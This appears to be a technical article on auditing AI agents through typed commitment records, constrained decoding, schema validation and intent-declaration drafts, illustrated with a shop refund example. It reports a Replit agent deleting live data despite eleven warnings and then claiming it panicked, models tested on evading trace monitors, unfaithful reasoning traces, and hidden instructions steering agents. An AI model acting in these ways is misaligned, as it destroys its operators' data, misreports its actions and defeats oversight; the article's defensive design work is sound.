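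These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. To the extent that flagging depends on traces, however, a model that reveals less in its traces would also be expected to draw fewer flags. OpenAI still wants to preserve trace monitoring, but it concludes that auditors need techniques that draw on more than the trace.

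### Why the object is different

The same model writes the trace and the tool call, but the tool call is a more reliable record of what the agent requested because the software acts on it. When the agent requests a refund, the shop's code pays the amount in `amount_cents`. That amount may be wrong, but it is the amount the agent requested. A sentence in the trace only describes the refund, and the description may be false.

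This works only if the software executes the checked record itself. If the agent instead filled in a record for the auditors and then called the payment tool separately, the record and the call could disagree, as the tag and the action did in about 1% of Wang's cases. The auditors would again have to compare what the agent said with what it did.

The advantage does not extend to every field. If the shop adds a field called `reason`, the payment code doesn't use it, and the validator accepts "customer returned the kettle" whether or not that was the reason. Putting an explanation in a schema makes it easier to find but no more reliable. The agent can still reason in free text before it fills in the object. Whether the required format reduces accuracy is a separate question.

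### Whether the reason belongs in the record

An accountant who finds that the shop refunded the lamp by mistake will want to know why. The record described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) would show her the tool name and arguments that the model proposed, but it deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions, so they make unstable records. They also raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging them. It is also doubtful that traces faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision, which is a further reason to leave them out, though the paper doesn't give it.

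Under this design, the accountant can show that the agent named the wrong item. If the log also includes what the agent had read, she can rule out some explanations, such as a wrong entry in the warehouse data. But she can't tell whether the agent confused the two items or gave in to a customer who insisted they had returned the lamp too. The shop would fix those faults differently.

Sato (2026), in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, takes the opposite view and would require the agent to state a reason before every action. Sato argues that permissions determine what an agent may do, but a reviewer also needs to know why the agent thought it should do it. The stated reason could also help decide whether the action goes ahead. For example, a shop might pay a refund immediately if the customer asked for one, but hold it if the agent only inferred from a complaint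 that she wanted one. The proposal is an individual IETF draft and still a work in progress.

Sato holds that nobody can fabricate the intent afterwards, because the software logs the reason before the action. This rules out a story made up after something goes wrong, like the Replit agent's claim that it panicked, but not a false reason written beforehand. The hint experiments found incomplete reasons in text that models wrote before answering. Sato's design also compares the action with the declared intent, which would catch an agent that declared a kettle refund and then paid for the lamp. But this comparison can't test whether the agent acted for the reason it declared.

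Using reasons in the check also creates an incentive to invent them. If "the customer asked for it" leads to faster payment, an agent under pressure to finish, or an attacker steering it, has an incentive to give that reason even if it is false. The shop would have to confirm the reason against the customer's messages, so the check would rely on those messages rather than on the agent's stated reason.

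Sato also relies on Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires logs for high-risk systems. But by Sato's summary, the logs must at minimum cover the period of operation, the objects processed and the data used, none of which is a statement of the model's reasons.

Stack Overflow would include a short justification and a confidence score, but neither would determine the outcome. Software never parses the agent's longer explanation to decide what to execute, and it rejects a request over the limit even if the agent reports a confidence of 0.99. A low score can send a request to a person, but this is only a rough precaution because models judge their own uncertainty poorly. The auditor gets an explanation that is easy to store and search. The risk is that readers will assume a tidy sentence next to the verified amount has been verified too.

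As a compromise, the shop could store the full trace elsewhere and put only its hash in the commitment record. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text, and it changes if the text changes. The accountant could then confirm that the trace she is reading is the one the shop stored for the refund. The shop could also restrict access to the trace, or delete it after a set period, without altering the commitment record.

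The hash proves that the trace's text is unaltered, but not that the reasons in it are true, so the accountant should treat the trace as testimony and weigh it against the order and the warehouse entry. An admission in the trace deserves more weight than an omission. If the trace includes the customer's claim that the shop had already agreed to a refund, the accountant has a lead worth following. If it doesn't, she can't conclude that the claim had no effect. Storing traces separately adds complexity, because the shop has a second store to protect, and it doesn't help a shop whose provider withholds traces or prohibits logging them. Once the shop deletes a trace, the hash shows only that the trace existed.

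The hint experiments suggest another way to find out why an agent acted. They established the hint's influence by running the same question with and without it, before anyone looked at the trace. A shop that had kept the agent's exact inputs could remove the customer's claim about an earlier agreement, run the case several times with payments disconnected, and see whether the agent still refunds the lamp. This test wouldn't rely on the agent's own explanation, but the answer would be statistical, and the shop would need access to the same version of the model.

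### Proposing without the power to execute

Separating the record from the reasoning achieves little if the agent can act by another route. In the kettle example, the shop's code checks each call to `issue_refund`. If the agent can also run shell commands on a machine that holds the payment company's password, it can send money without making that call, and no commitment record will exist. SaaStr largely attributes the Replit deletion to this kind of access, since the agent could reach live data directly while developing the app.

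Stack Overflow's remedy is to replace the agent's tools that change anything with a single tool, `emit_policy_proposal`, which submits a typed request. The agent can still look things up. Separate software holds the passwords, checks the request against limits the agent can't edit, and carries it out if it passes. Despite its name, the proposal counts as a commitment, like a refund awaiting a manager's approval.

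In Stack Overflow's example, an AI insurance agent is allowed to quote for properties worth up to £10 million and receives an application for one worth £15 million. The agent can request the quote and write a persuasive explanation, but the software rejects the request and passes it to a senior underwriter. The same happens if an attacker's hidden instructions in the application have taken over the agent's reasoning, because the software still applies the limit to whatever the agent requests.

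Replit followed the same principle after the deletion. It began giving each app separate development and production databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. This protects the live data even if the agent ignores every instruction, as it ignored eleven warnings in capitals before the deletion.

The split can't stop a bad request that falls within the limits. If an attacker persuades the shop's agent to refund the lamp, which the limits allow, the executing software will pay unless it checks the warehouse data. That software also becomes the most valuable target because it holds the passwords. Stack Overflow lists more routine drawbacks: a delay on every action, limits that somebody must write and keep current, extra storage, and thresholds that either send staff too many exceptions or hide the important ones. It describes the design as excessive for an assistant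 that only finds and summarises information, but worthwhile where a wrong action would cost much more than the controls.

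## How a model is made to follow a schema, and what that costs

Before a validator can pass a refund, the agent has to produce an object that fits the schema. To make a model do this, developers can describe the schema in the prompt, return failed outputs to the model with the error message, or block it, as it writes, from producing any text that would break the schema. Many systems combine these methods.

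### Asking in the prompt

The simplest method is to paste the schema into the model's instructions and add "return only JSON". Models usually follow the schema, but this method doesn't guarantee it.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured how often nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced output that fit a schema. The models answered general-knowledge and financial questions in three steps: identify the people or things involved, gather facts about them, and write the answer. Each step had its own schema, written in Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. In August 2026 Verma collected 3,997 attempts, including retries. Of the 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% passed validation.

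| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | JSON wrapped in a code fence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | JSON wrapped in a code fence |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | The schema itself, not a filled-in record |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
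| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text over the length limit |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong pattern |

A code fence is a row of three backticks that marks a block of code in a chat window. The prompt included an instruction not to use one, but all 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts did. Software can easily strip a fence, but when Verma removed the fences from 681 failed outputs, only 48.0% passed. Most of the others also had a text field that was too long.

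Some of the failures reflect the schema more than the model. Verma required identifiers to start with a letter, so one of the GPT-5.6 models failed when it turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`. Sonnet 4.6 often went slightly over the length limits. When Verma raised the limits and rechecked the same stored outputs, Sonnet 4.6's failures fell from 28 to 10.

### Sending the error back

A developer can add a validator and let the model try again:

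1. The model writes a record.
2. The validator checks it and reports any error, such as a `currency` that is neither EUR nor GBP.
3. The software adds the failed record and the error message to the conversation, and asks for a corrected version.
4. The loop ends when a record passes or the model runs out of tries. Verma allowed three retries.

Retrying worked well in Verma's study. Of the 704 first attempts that failed, 679 led to a valid record within three retries. But Haiku 4.5 used 9.36 attempts per completed question, when three would have been enough if every step had passed the first time. The three GPT-5.6 models used between 3.1 and 3.2.

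Haiku wasted some retries because the error message didn't mention that a field was too long. If a record has both a code fence around it and an overlong field, the validator reports only that it can't read the JSON. The model gets the message about length only after it removes the fence. Haiku ran out of retries on 24 steps, and in each of them a field was over its limit in all four attempts. Verma suggests stripping the fence before writing the error message, but didn't test this. The study also had no retries without an error message, so it can't separate the effect of the message from that of trying again.

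A case study on JSON Schema's website describes retry loops as expensive, slow and unreliable. The case study is about .txt, a company whose business is the alternative to retrying, which is to block invalid text during generation. Verma's figures support that description of retry loops for Haiku 4.5, but barely for the GPT-5.6 models.

For an auditor, the greater worry is that a retry can push the model to invent a value. Suppose the customer writes "I sent it back last week, where's my money?" and the agent hasn't looked up the order. The agent can't tell which item she means, so an accurate record would leave out `item`. The validator rejects that record because `item` is required. The error message identifies the missing field but not the correct value, and the model could pass validation on the next attempt by guessing "lamp".

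Verma's study can't show how often this happens, because it measured whether records fit the schema, not whether their contents were true. A made-up item would have counted as a successful repair. The shop can reduce the risk by sending a misplaced quotation mark back to the model, but looking up the order or asking the customer when an item is missing. If the shop has kept the failed attempts, an accountant can see that `item` was absent from the first and "lamp" in the second, which is a good reason to check where "lamp" came from.

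### Blocking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid record in the first place. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

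1. The software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which text may come next after any partial record.
2. The model computes a probability for each possible next token.
3. The software uses the grammar to mark each token as allowed or disallowed.
4. It sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the record and returns to step 2, until the record is complete.

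If *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

$$
p'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } t \in A \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

At the start of the refund record, the grammar allows only an opening curly bracket. After `"currency": "` it allows only tokens that lead to EUR or GBP, so the model can't write "euros".

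Constrained decoding can be faster or slower than ordinary generation, depending on the software. Geng and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on schemas for function calls. It took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token with no constraint, 6.4 with the Guidance framework, and 30.3 with the Outlines framework. Guidance is fast because it fills in text the schema already determines, such as field names, without running the model. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

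The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so an organization that runs its own model can apply it directly, while one that rents a model depends on whatever strict mode the provider offers.

### When the schema leaves no room for uncertainty

The agent is filling in the refund for the customer who wrote "I sent it back last week" and has reached the `item` field. Suppose that, with no constraint, the model gives "lamp" a probability of 0.30, "kettle" 0.20, and text asking which item she means 0.50. For simplicity, each of these is one token.

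If the schema allows only the two items, their probabilities add up to 0.50. The formula gives 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 for "lamp" and 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 for "kettle". The agent will therefore probably name the lamp, which the customer still has, and will certainly do so if the software always picks the most probable token.

The constraint only removed the model's option to ask a question. It gave the model no new reason to prefer the lamp, which was already one and a half times as likely as the kettle. The stored record contains `"item": "lamp"`, just as it would if the model had been certain, so the accountant can't tell that the most likely continuation was to ask the customer.

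The shop can fix this by adding a third value, `"unclear_ask_customer"`, to the list:

| Value | No constraint | Two items allowed | "Unclear" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| kettle | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Text asking which item | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| unclear_ask_customer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes the model moves all of its 0.50 to the new value. The software can't make that shift, because the formula only rescales the probabilities the model gives to allowed tokens. If the instructions never explain the new value, the model might give it only 0.10. The allowed total would then be 0.60, "lamp" would get 0.50, and "unclear" would get 0.17. The shop therefore has to explain in the prompt or the schema when to use the new value, and test whether the model uses it.

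The rest of the schema has to allow for uncertainty too. The refund schema in the kettle example requires an amount of at least one cent, so the agent would still have to make up an amount when the item is unclear. A separate tool for asking the customer avoids this problem, because the agent can call it without filling in a refund.

Blocking one token at a time can also distort the choice between valid answers. Suppose the order lists a "desk lamp" and a "kettle". The model gives "desk" a probability of 0.60 and "kettle" 0.40, but after "desk" it gives "fan" 0.90 and "lamp" 0.10. The grammar allows "desk" because it could lead to "desk lamp", then blocks "fan", so the agent ends up with the desk lamp 60% of the time. Without blocking, the model would produce "desk lamp" with a probability of 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 and "kettle" with 0.40, so 87% of its valid answers would be the kettle and 13%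 the desk lamp. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods exist to correct this distortion, but they need many samples for each prompt.

### Whether a strict format harms reasoning

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on the same questions in free text and under increasingly strict formats. On reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of a set of school maths problems in free text and 74.7% when asked for JSON of any shape, but only 49.3% when the prompt specified the fields. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

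Tam and colleagues also tested OpenAI's then-new Structured Outputs on GPT-4o mini. The differences were much smaller and went in both directions. Accuracy on the maths problems was 91.7% with Structured Outputs, against 94.6% in free text. On a puzzle where the model gives the last letters of several names, it was 86.1%, against 83.1% in free text.

Will Kurt of .txt, which develops Outlines, disputed the findings in *Say What You Mean*. He pointed out that one of the JSON prompts for Llama 3 8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. He reran the last-letter puzzle with a prompt that showed the format and put a reasoning field before the answer. Accuracy was 77% with the format enforced and 73% without. The puzzle set has 150 questions, so the gap is about six answers. Kurt has a commercial interest in the result and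 tested only one small model, but he showed that much of the harm to that model came from poor prompts.

*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, on dylancastillo.co, calls his rebuttal very compelling for Llama 3 8B but, as its title indicates, does not accept his conclusion.

Banerjee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why some formats must limit a model. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It can handle longer problems by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token adds a round of computation that builds on the earlier ones. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has just one round of computation in which to reach its answer.

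One example is deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. A model that can write out its steps can in principle solve this for a network of any size, but a model limited to a one-token answer can't, unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NL are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and NL contains those that a machine allowed to guess can solve with very little memory. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ. The proof applies only when the list of possible outputs is finite, so it doesn't cover a schema with an unlimited free-text field before the answer.

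CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose, leaves the model free to reason until it writes an opening marker, such as `<<`. The software then applies the grammar until the closing marker. They tested it on maths problems with symbols in place of numbers:

| Model | Answer only, constrained | Free reasoning, no constraint | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
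| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

Reasoning makes the output longer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote about 159 tokens per problem with CRANE and 27 when it gave only a constrained answer. In a second test, on translating English into formal logic, the grammar already allowed the models to reason in comments. Constrained output beat free reasoning on all three models in that test, although CRANE still did better on each. This suggests that the harm comes more from leaving no space to reason than from the constraint itself.

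Geng and colleagues also found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4%, even on school maths. Guidance performed best in their benchmark, which the Guidance project hosts, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### Valid but wrong answers from small models

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Two Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM2-1.7B, with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, each solved 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Ray compared JSON requested in the prompt with a schema enforced by constrained decoding:

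| | Asked in the prompt | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Output fits and answer is correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output fits but answer is wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

For software that can use only valid records, the loss was just one percentage point, because many of the correct answers from the prompt-only method came in broken JSON. Enforcing the schema had a larger effect on the type of error, with nearly every failure becoming a valid record with a wrong answer.

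In a second test, which was closer to a refund, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Both methods always produced valid records, but 91.5% of the entries were correct with the prompt alone and 48.0% with the schema enforced. Almost all the errors were in the meeting's length. In one, the model recorded a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes. The request contained all the details, so a lack of space for reasoning doesn't obviously explain this result.

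Enforcing the schema made SmolLM2 more accurate, because the model was so poor at producing JSON without enforcement. Its accuracy also depended on which software enforced the schema. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, the largest model Ray tested, still fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

None of these accuracy studies tested a large current model. Verma tested recent models, but measured only whether outputs fit the schema and did not include constrained decoding. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy a shop that rents a leading model would lose, though GPT-4o mini's results suggest that the loss could be small. The shop can measure it by running the same past requests with strict mode on and off and comparing the items and amounts with the correct ones. Ray recommends this kind of paired test, with a separate count of records that are valid but wrong.

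### Reasoning before the answer

A model writes from left to right, so reasoning can help an answer only if it comes first. In Tam and colleagues' last-letter test, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the `answer` field before the `reason` field. The model answered without working anything out, then wrote an explanation. Programs that read JSON generally ignore the order of fields, so a validator would accept the record in either order.

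Developers can put the reasoning first by adding a reasoning field before the answer in the same object, as Kurt did, or by letting the model solve the problem in free text and fill in the schema afterwards. Ray compared both approaches in a study of four models, with 20 problems of each type. The models answered 26.8% of problems correctly under an enforced schema with only an answer field, 36.5% with an added reasoning field, and 40.7% when they filled in the schema afterwards. Ray treats these figures as guidance for design because the samples were small.

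Filling in the form afterwards can introduce copying errors. Tam and colleagues found that this approach nearly matched free text for most models but made Llama 3 8B somewhat less accurate. It also preserves the plain text when the form fails. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that writes a plain-text reflection on its work and then converts it into structured records. If the conversion fails, the reflection stays in the logs.

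The shop's agent already writes its reasoning trace before the tool call, but the order of fields inside the call can still matter. In the refund schema, `item` comes second, so the model names the item almost immediately. The shop could put an `items_back_in_warehouse` field before it, which would make the model copy "kettle" from the order data before choosing what to refund. The validator could then compare that field with the warehouse's entry.

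### Schemas that the software can't enforce

Constrained decoding works only for the parts of JSON Schema that the software supports. Geng and colleagues tested six systems, including OpenAI's and Google's, on 9,558 real schemas. The best system supported twice as many as the worst.

They distinguish three meanings of "support". A system has declared coverage if it accepts the schema without an error. It has empirical coverage if the outputs in the test fit the schema. It has true coverage only if it allows every valid record and blocks every invalid one. A system that silently ignored the refund schema's one-cent `minimum` would accept the schema and pass a test in which the model happened to write 4800, but it would still let the model write 0.

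True coverage is hard to measure because a schema can allow infinitely many valid records. Geng and colleagues instead divided empirical coverage by declared coverage to estimate how far a developer can trust a system that accepts a schema. OpenAI's and Google's systems supported the fewest schemas on all but one of the datasets, but were very reliable on those they accepted. For an audit, rejecting a schema is better than accepting it and then failing to follow it, because the developer can see the rejection before the agent handles its first refund. The results date from January 2025, and providers have since changed what they support.

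Later benchmarks test more closely whether the values are right. Shapiro and colleagues list StructEval, SOB, LLMStructBench and ExtractBench. According to Verma, SOB scores values only in outputs that fit the schema, while ExtractBench compares extracted values with correct ones using a rule suited to each field.

Retrying has an advantage here because it can use any check a programmer can write. Shapiro and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that checking and retrying could handle more real schemas than constrained decoding alone. Some rules, such as a requirement that two fields agree, often lie outside JSON Schema. Verma therefore expects developers to keep a validator even when they use constrained decoding.

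### Outputs that stop early or refuse

Constrained decoding guarantees that the text so far could still become a valid record, but not that the model will finish it. Most systems limit the number of tokens in a response, and a model that reaches the limit stops even if the record is incomplete. In Verma's study, one response from Sonnet 5 used all 4,096 permitted tokens and came back empty, probably because the model reached the limit before it wrote any visible text.

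A looser format can make this worse. Cohere, a language model provider, warns that if the prompt doesn't also ask for JSON, a model in its JSON mode may keep producing characters until it runs out of space.

A cut-off refund record is usually harmless, because the closing bracket is missing and the validator rejects it. It becomes dangerous if the shop's software repairs broken JSON. Suppose `amount_cents` is the last field and the output stops after `48`, two digits short of 4800. A tool that adds the missing bracket would turn this into a valid refund of 48 cents. The shop should discard any response that reached the token limit, even if a repaired version would fit the schema.

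Refusals create a different problem. If a customer asks the agent to refund someone else's order, the model may respond with an apology, which doesn't fit the refund schema. The provider can let the apology through and leave the shop's software to recognise it, or enforce the schema without exception and force the model to fill in a refund. The shop can avoid that choice by giving the agent a valid way to decline, such as a tool called `decline_request`, which would also leave the accountant a record of the refusal.

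## The fields of a commitment record

The refund call in the kettle example has four fields: the order, the item, the amount and the currency. The shop's software needs nothing more to pay €48.00. But an accountant who reads the call six months later can't tell which agent made it, what rule allowed it, or whether the shop had already paid once. A full record adds this information:

```json
{
  "record_id": "cr-000731",
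  "schema_version": "2.0",
  "created_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:07Z",
  "agent_id": "support-agent-07",
  "principal_id": "shop",
  "authority_ref": "refund-policy-v12",
  "action": "refund_item",
  "order_id": "1042",
  "item": "kettle",
  "amount_cents": 4800,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "preconditions": ["item_in_warehouse", "item_not_yet_refunded"],
  "evidence_refs": ["warehouse-5518", "customer-message-3"],
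  "reversibility": "needs_recipient",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-06T09:14:07Z",
  "idempotency_key": "refund-1042-kettle",
  "confirmation_ref": "conf-2207"
}
```

### What each field is for

Other documents use `record_id` to refer to the record, and `schema_version` identifies the rules the record had to pass. Without the version, the accountant might check an old record against today's rules and report errors in fields that were valid when the record was written.

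`agent_id` identifies the software that requested the refund, and `principal_id` identifies its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Here the principal is the shop, which owes the money. Microsoft's *Audit Layer*, a short design for logging what agents do, makes a related distinction between the agent and the human user, and requires both identifiers in every event. If the shop ran its agent under an employee's login and stored only that login, the employee could be blamed for a refund she never saw.

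`authority_ref` identifies the rule that allowed the payment, in this case version 12 of the shop's refund policy. The accountant can use it to tell whether the agent broke the rules or followed a bad rule. The version matters because the shop may have raised its limits since the payment. An agent's limits also have to hold when it delegates to another agent. *Intent Provenance Protocol*, an Internet-Draft from July 2026, would issue signed tokens and prevent any derived token from exceeding the scope of its parent, so a support agent with a €100.00 limit couldn't authorise a helper agent to refund €500.00.

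The `action` field takes one value from a closed list, so the accountant can find every refund with a single query. In Microsoft's design, the action can be any text string. One developer could log "refund" and another "payment.reverse", and a search for one would miss the other.

`order_id` and `item` identify what the agent acted on, which the amount alone can't show. If the customer had bought two kettles, even `item` would be ambiguous, and the shop would need the line number on the order. `amount_cents` needs `currency` because 4800 could otherwise mean £48.00.

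`preconditions` lists what must be true when the payment is made, while `evidence_refs` lists the stored documents behind the request. Suppose a colleague refunds the kettle by hand at 09:20 and a manager approves the agent's request at 10:00. The warehouse entry is still genuine, but `item_not_yet_refunded` is now false, so the software should stop the payment. Without the preconditions, the software would have no list of what to recheck, and the accountant couldn't see what the shop had meant to check. The evidence references let her read the sources herself. *LIP-4D* (2026), another Internet-Draft, also has agents submit short claims with verifiable evidence and deliberately excludes their private reasoning.

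The `reversibility` field records how hard the action is to undo. The value `needs_recipient` means the shop can recover the money only if the customer cooperates. An auditor can use this field to see whether the shop applied its strictest checks to the actions that were hardest to undo.

`expires_at` is the latest time the software may carry out the refund. Without it, a manager back from holiday could approve a two-week-old request for a customer who had since accepted a replacement kettle.

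`idempotency_key` makes a repeated request count once. If the connection drops after the shop sends a refund request, the shop doesn't know whether the payment company received it. The shop can send the request again with the same key, and a payment company that supports these keys will pay only once. The key also lets the accountant distinguish one refund sent twice from two refunds. Each refund needs its own key. If the shop built the key from the order number and the amount, the lamp and the kettle would share a key, and a later refund for the lamp would look like a repeat.

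`confirmation_ref` identifies the manager's stored approval. It stays empty until she answers, and the software can't pay the refund while it is empty. Without this field, the accountant could tell that the agent asked for the refund but not that anyone with authority agreed to it.

### Who fills in each field

| Filled in by | Fields |
|---|---|
| Model | `action`, `order_id`, `item`, `amount_cents`, `currency`, `evidence_refs` |
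| Surrounding software | `record_id`, `schema_version`, `created_at`, `agent_id`, `principal_id`, `authority_ref`, `preconditions`, `reversibility`, `expires_at`, `idempotency_key` |
| Person | The approval behind `confirmation_ref` |

In advance, someone at the shop writes the refund policy and decides which preconditions and degree of reversibility go with each type of action. The software then copies these into the record.

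The model's tool schema should contain only the fields in the first row. With `additionalProperties` set to false, the validator rejects a call in which the model adds an `agent_id`. After the call passes, the software adds the remaining fields and checks the complete record against a second, fuller schema.

OpenAI's advice against making a model fill in what the software already knows is mainly about avoiding errors. The advice matters more for identity, time, authority and counts because other checks depend on these fields. An agent that could write them could get past those checks by mistake, or because an attacker told it to.

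A model can write any name in an identity field, including one it read in a customer's message. The shop's software can instead take the name from the credential the agent used to connect. But a name supplied by software isn't always verified. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools that other people run, the connecting software is supposed to give its name with each request. The protocol doesn't verify that name, and servers aren't supposed to rely on it for security decisions.

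A language model has no clock and can only copy or guess a date from the text it is given, so an expiry based on its answer might be wrong by years. Letting an agent choose its own `authority_ref` is a more direct problem, because the agent could choose the most generous policy the shop ever had.

Counts depend on history that the model may not have. If the shop allows one refund per item, the agent in a new conversation may have no record of a refund already made in another. The software can count the payments in its log.

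Alternatively, the model can write the identifiers and the software can check them. In the Intent Declaration Primitive, the agent fills in the identifiers of its credential and of the object it wants to change, and Sato has the software reject the request if either is wrong. This is safe because nothing relies on the agent's version. A mismatch could also reveal that the agent has confused two cases. But a miscopied character would block a legitimate refund, so a shop that already has the identifier gains little by asking the model for it.

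It is less clear whether the model or the software should supply the amount. The software could look up the kettle's price and fill in 4800, but then it couldn't handle a partial refund for a scratch. If the model supplies the amount, the software can compare it with the price. In this example, the comparison wouldn't catch a mix-up between the two items because they cost the same.

The model has to supply the evidence references, since only it can indicate which documents it relied on. The software can confirm that the agent had received those documents before it made the request, but not that they influenced the decision.

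### The Intent Declaration Primitive

Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive is much more detailed than Microsoft's eight-field event, but it is one author's Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard. Draft 04 appeared on 10 June 2026. Draft 05 replaced it on 30 June and expires on 30 December. The required reading for draft 05 includes three more drafts by Sato.

The agent sends its declaration in the same call as its request. Enforcement software checks the declaration's format, then signs and logs the declaration before applying the operator's rules. The declaration stays in the log even if the software denies the request under those rules.

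Draft 04 requires eleven fields, including four identifiers. The agent names the action it wants in `requested_action`, and describes what the action is for in `declared_goal`, in up to 500 characters. `confidence_level` is a number from 0 to 1, and `hem_urgency` states whether a person should decide. `reasoning_basis` combines up to 1,000 characters of explanation with one of these types:

| Type | How it might apply to the kettle |
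|---|---|
| `RULE_BASED` | The policy allows a refund once an item is back, and the kettle is back |
| `INFERENCE` | The customer complained, and the agent concluded that she wants a refund |
| `INSTRUCTION` | A manager told the agent to pay |
| `UNCERTAINTY_REDUCTION` | The agent looks up the order before deciding |
| `MISSION_STAGE` | The refund moves a larger declared task to its next stage |
| `RETRY_CONTINUATION` | The rules denied an earlier attempt, and the kettle has since arrived |

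A single refund can fit several types. For example, a customer might ask for her money back, and the agent might infer that she means the kettle and then apply a rule to it. The agent has to choose one type, so an auditor couldn't use a count of `INFERENCE` entries to work out how many refunds involved a guess. The list of types isn't fully closed, because under draft 04 the software must log a declaration with an unrecognised type and may not reject it for that reason.

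None of the required fields holds an amount. An operator could put 4800 in the optional `metadata` field, but under draft 04 the software stores that field without interpreting it. So the declaration could accompany the refund record but not replace it.

Sato's worked example has nine log entries:

1. An agent requests a payment, giving `INFERENCE` as the basis, and the rules deny it. This produces three entries: the declaration, the denial and a summary of the result.
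2. The agent tries again with `RETRY_CONTINUATION`. It explains that the payment exceeds its limit and asks for a person. The software logs the new declaration and a result showing that the request is waiting.
3. A person approves, and the agent resubmits with `INSTRUCTION`, citing the approval. The log gains the last four entries: the declaration, the payment, the result and a check that the action matched the declaration.

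The software uses its own log to count how many times it has already denied the action, and it must not accept that number from the agent. In one of Sato's sample rules, three denials block any further attempt. The count covers only the current session, so a customer could reset it by opening a new chat. A shop that wanted to stop repeated attempts would do better to keep a count for each order.

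The check that an action matches its declaration compares only the action's name, not the goal or the explanation. If an agent declared a kettle refund and then paid for the lamp, the check would catch it only if the shop used different action names for the two. Sato lists three possible causes of a mismatch: a software error, an agent compromised after the declaration, and an attack on the gap between the declaration and the action. The check therefore tests only whether the system carried out the request it received.

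Draft 04 treats any difference between the two names as a critical finding, which stops the session until a person has dealt with it. In draft 05, Sato reduces a mismatch to a warning. A partial match, in which the two names belong to the same family of actions, is for information only.

The log can show when an agent declared its intent, but not whether the declaration was sincere. Both drafts acknowledge this in a section headed "Declaration, Not Proof", though they also call it "structurally impossible" to fabricate intent afterwards.

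The claim about timing also depends on who holds the signing key. At the lowest of Sato's three conformance levels, the enforcement software can be a library that runs inside the agent's application. Draft 04 lets that application manage the key, so someone who controls the application could sign a new declaration with an old date. Sato calls the protection at this level probabilistic and recommends registering records with an outside transparency log to compensate.

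Draft 05 goes further and argues, "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not." But if the kettle was declared returned, the accountant could rebut that declaration by finding no kettle in the warehouse's records.

### Self-reported confidence

One of draft 04's sample rules lets an agent close a booking on the sole condition that it declares a confidence of at least 0.8. An agent could satisfy this rule by writing 0.8. Draft 05 forbids operators from granting extra privileges on confidence alone, and adds a warning for agents whose declared confidence doesn't match their results.

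The warning compares an agent's declared confidence with whether the rules deny its actions. If an agent declares a confidence of 0.95 and refunds the lamp, the software counts this as a success as long as the rules allow the refund. An agent that often makes wrong decisions within the rules would therefore look well calibrated, while a cautious agent working under strict rules might not.

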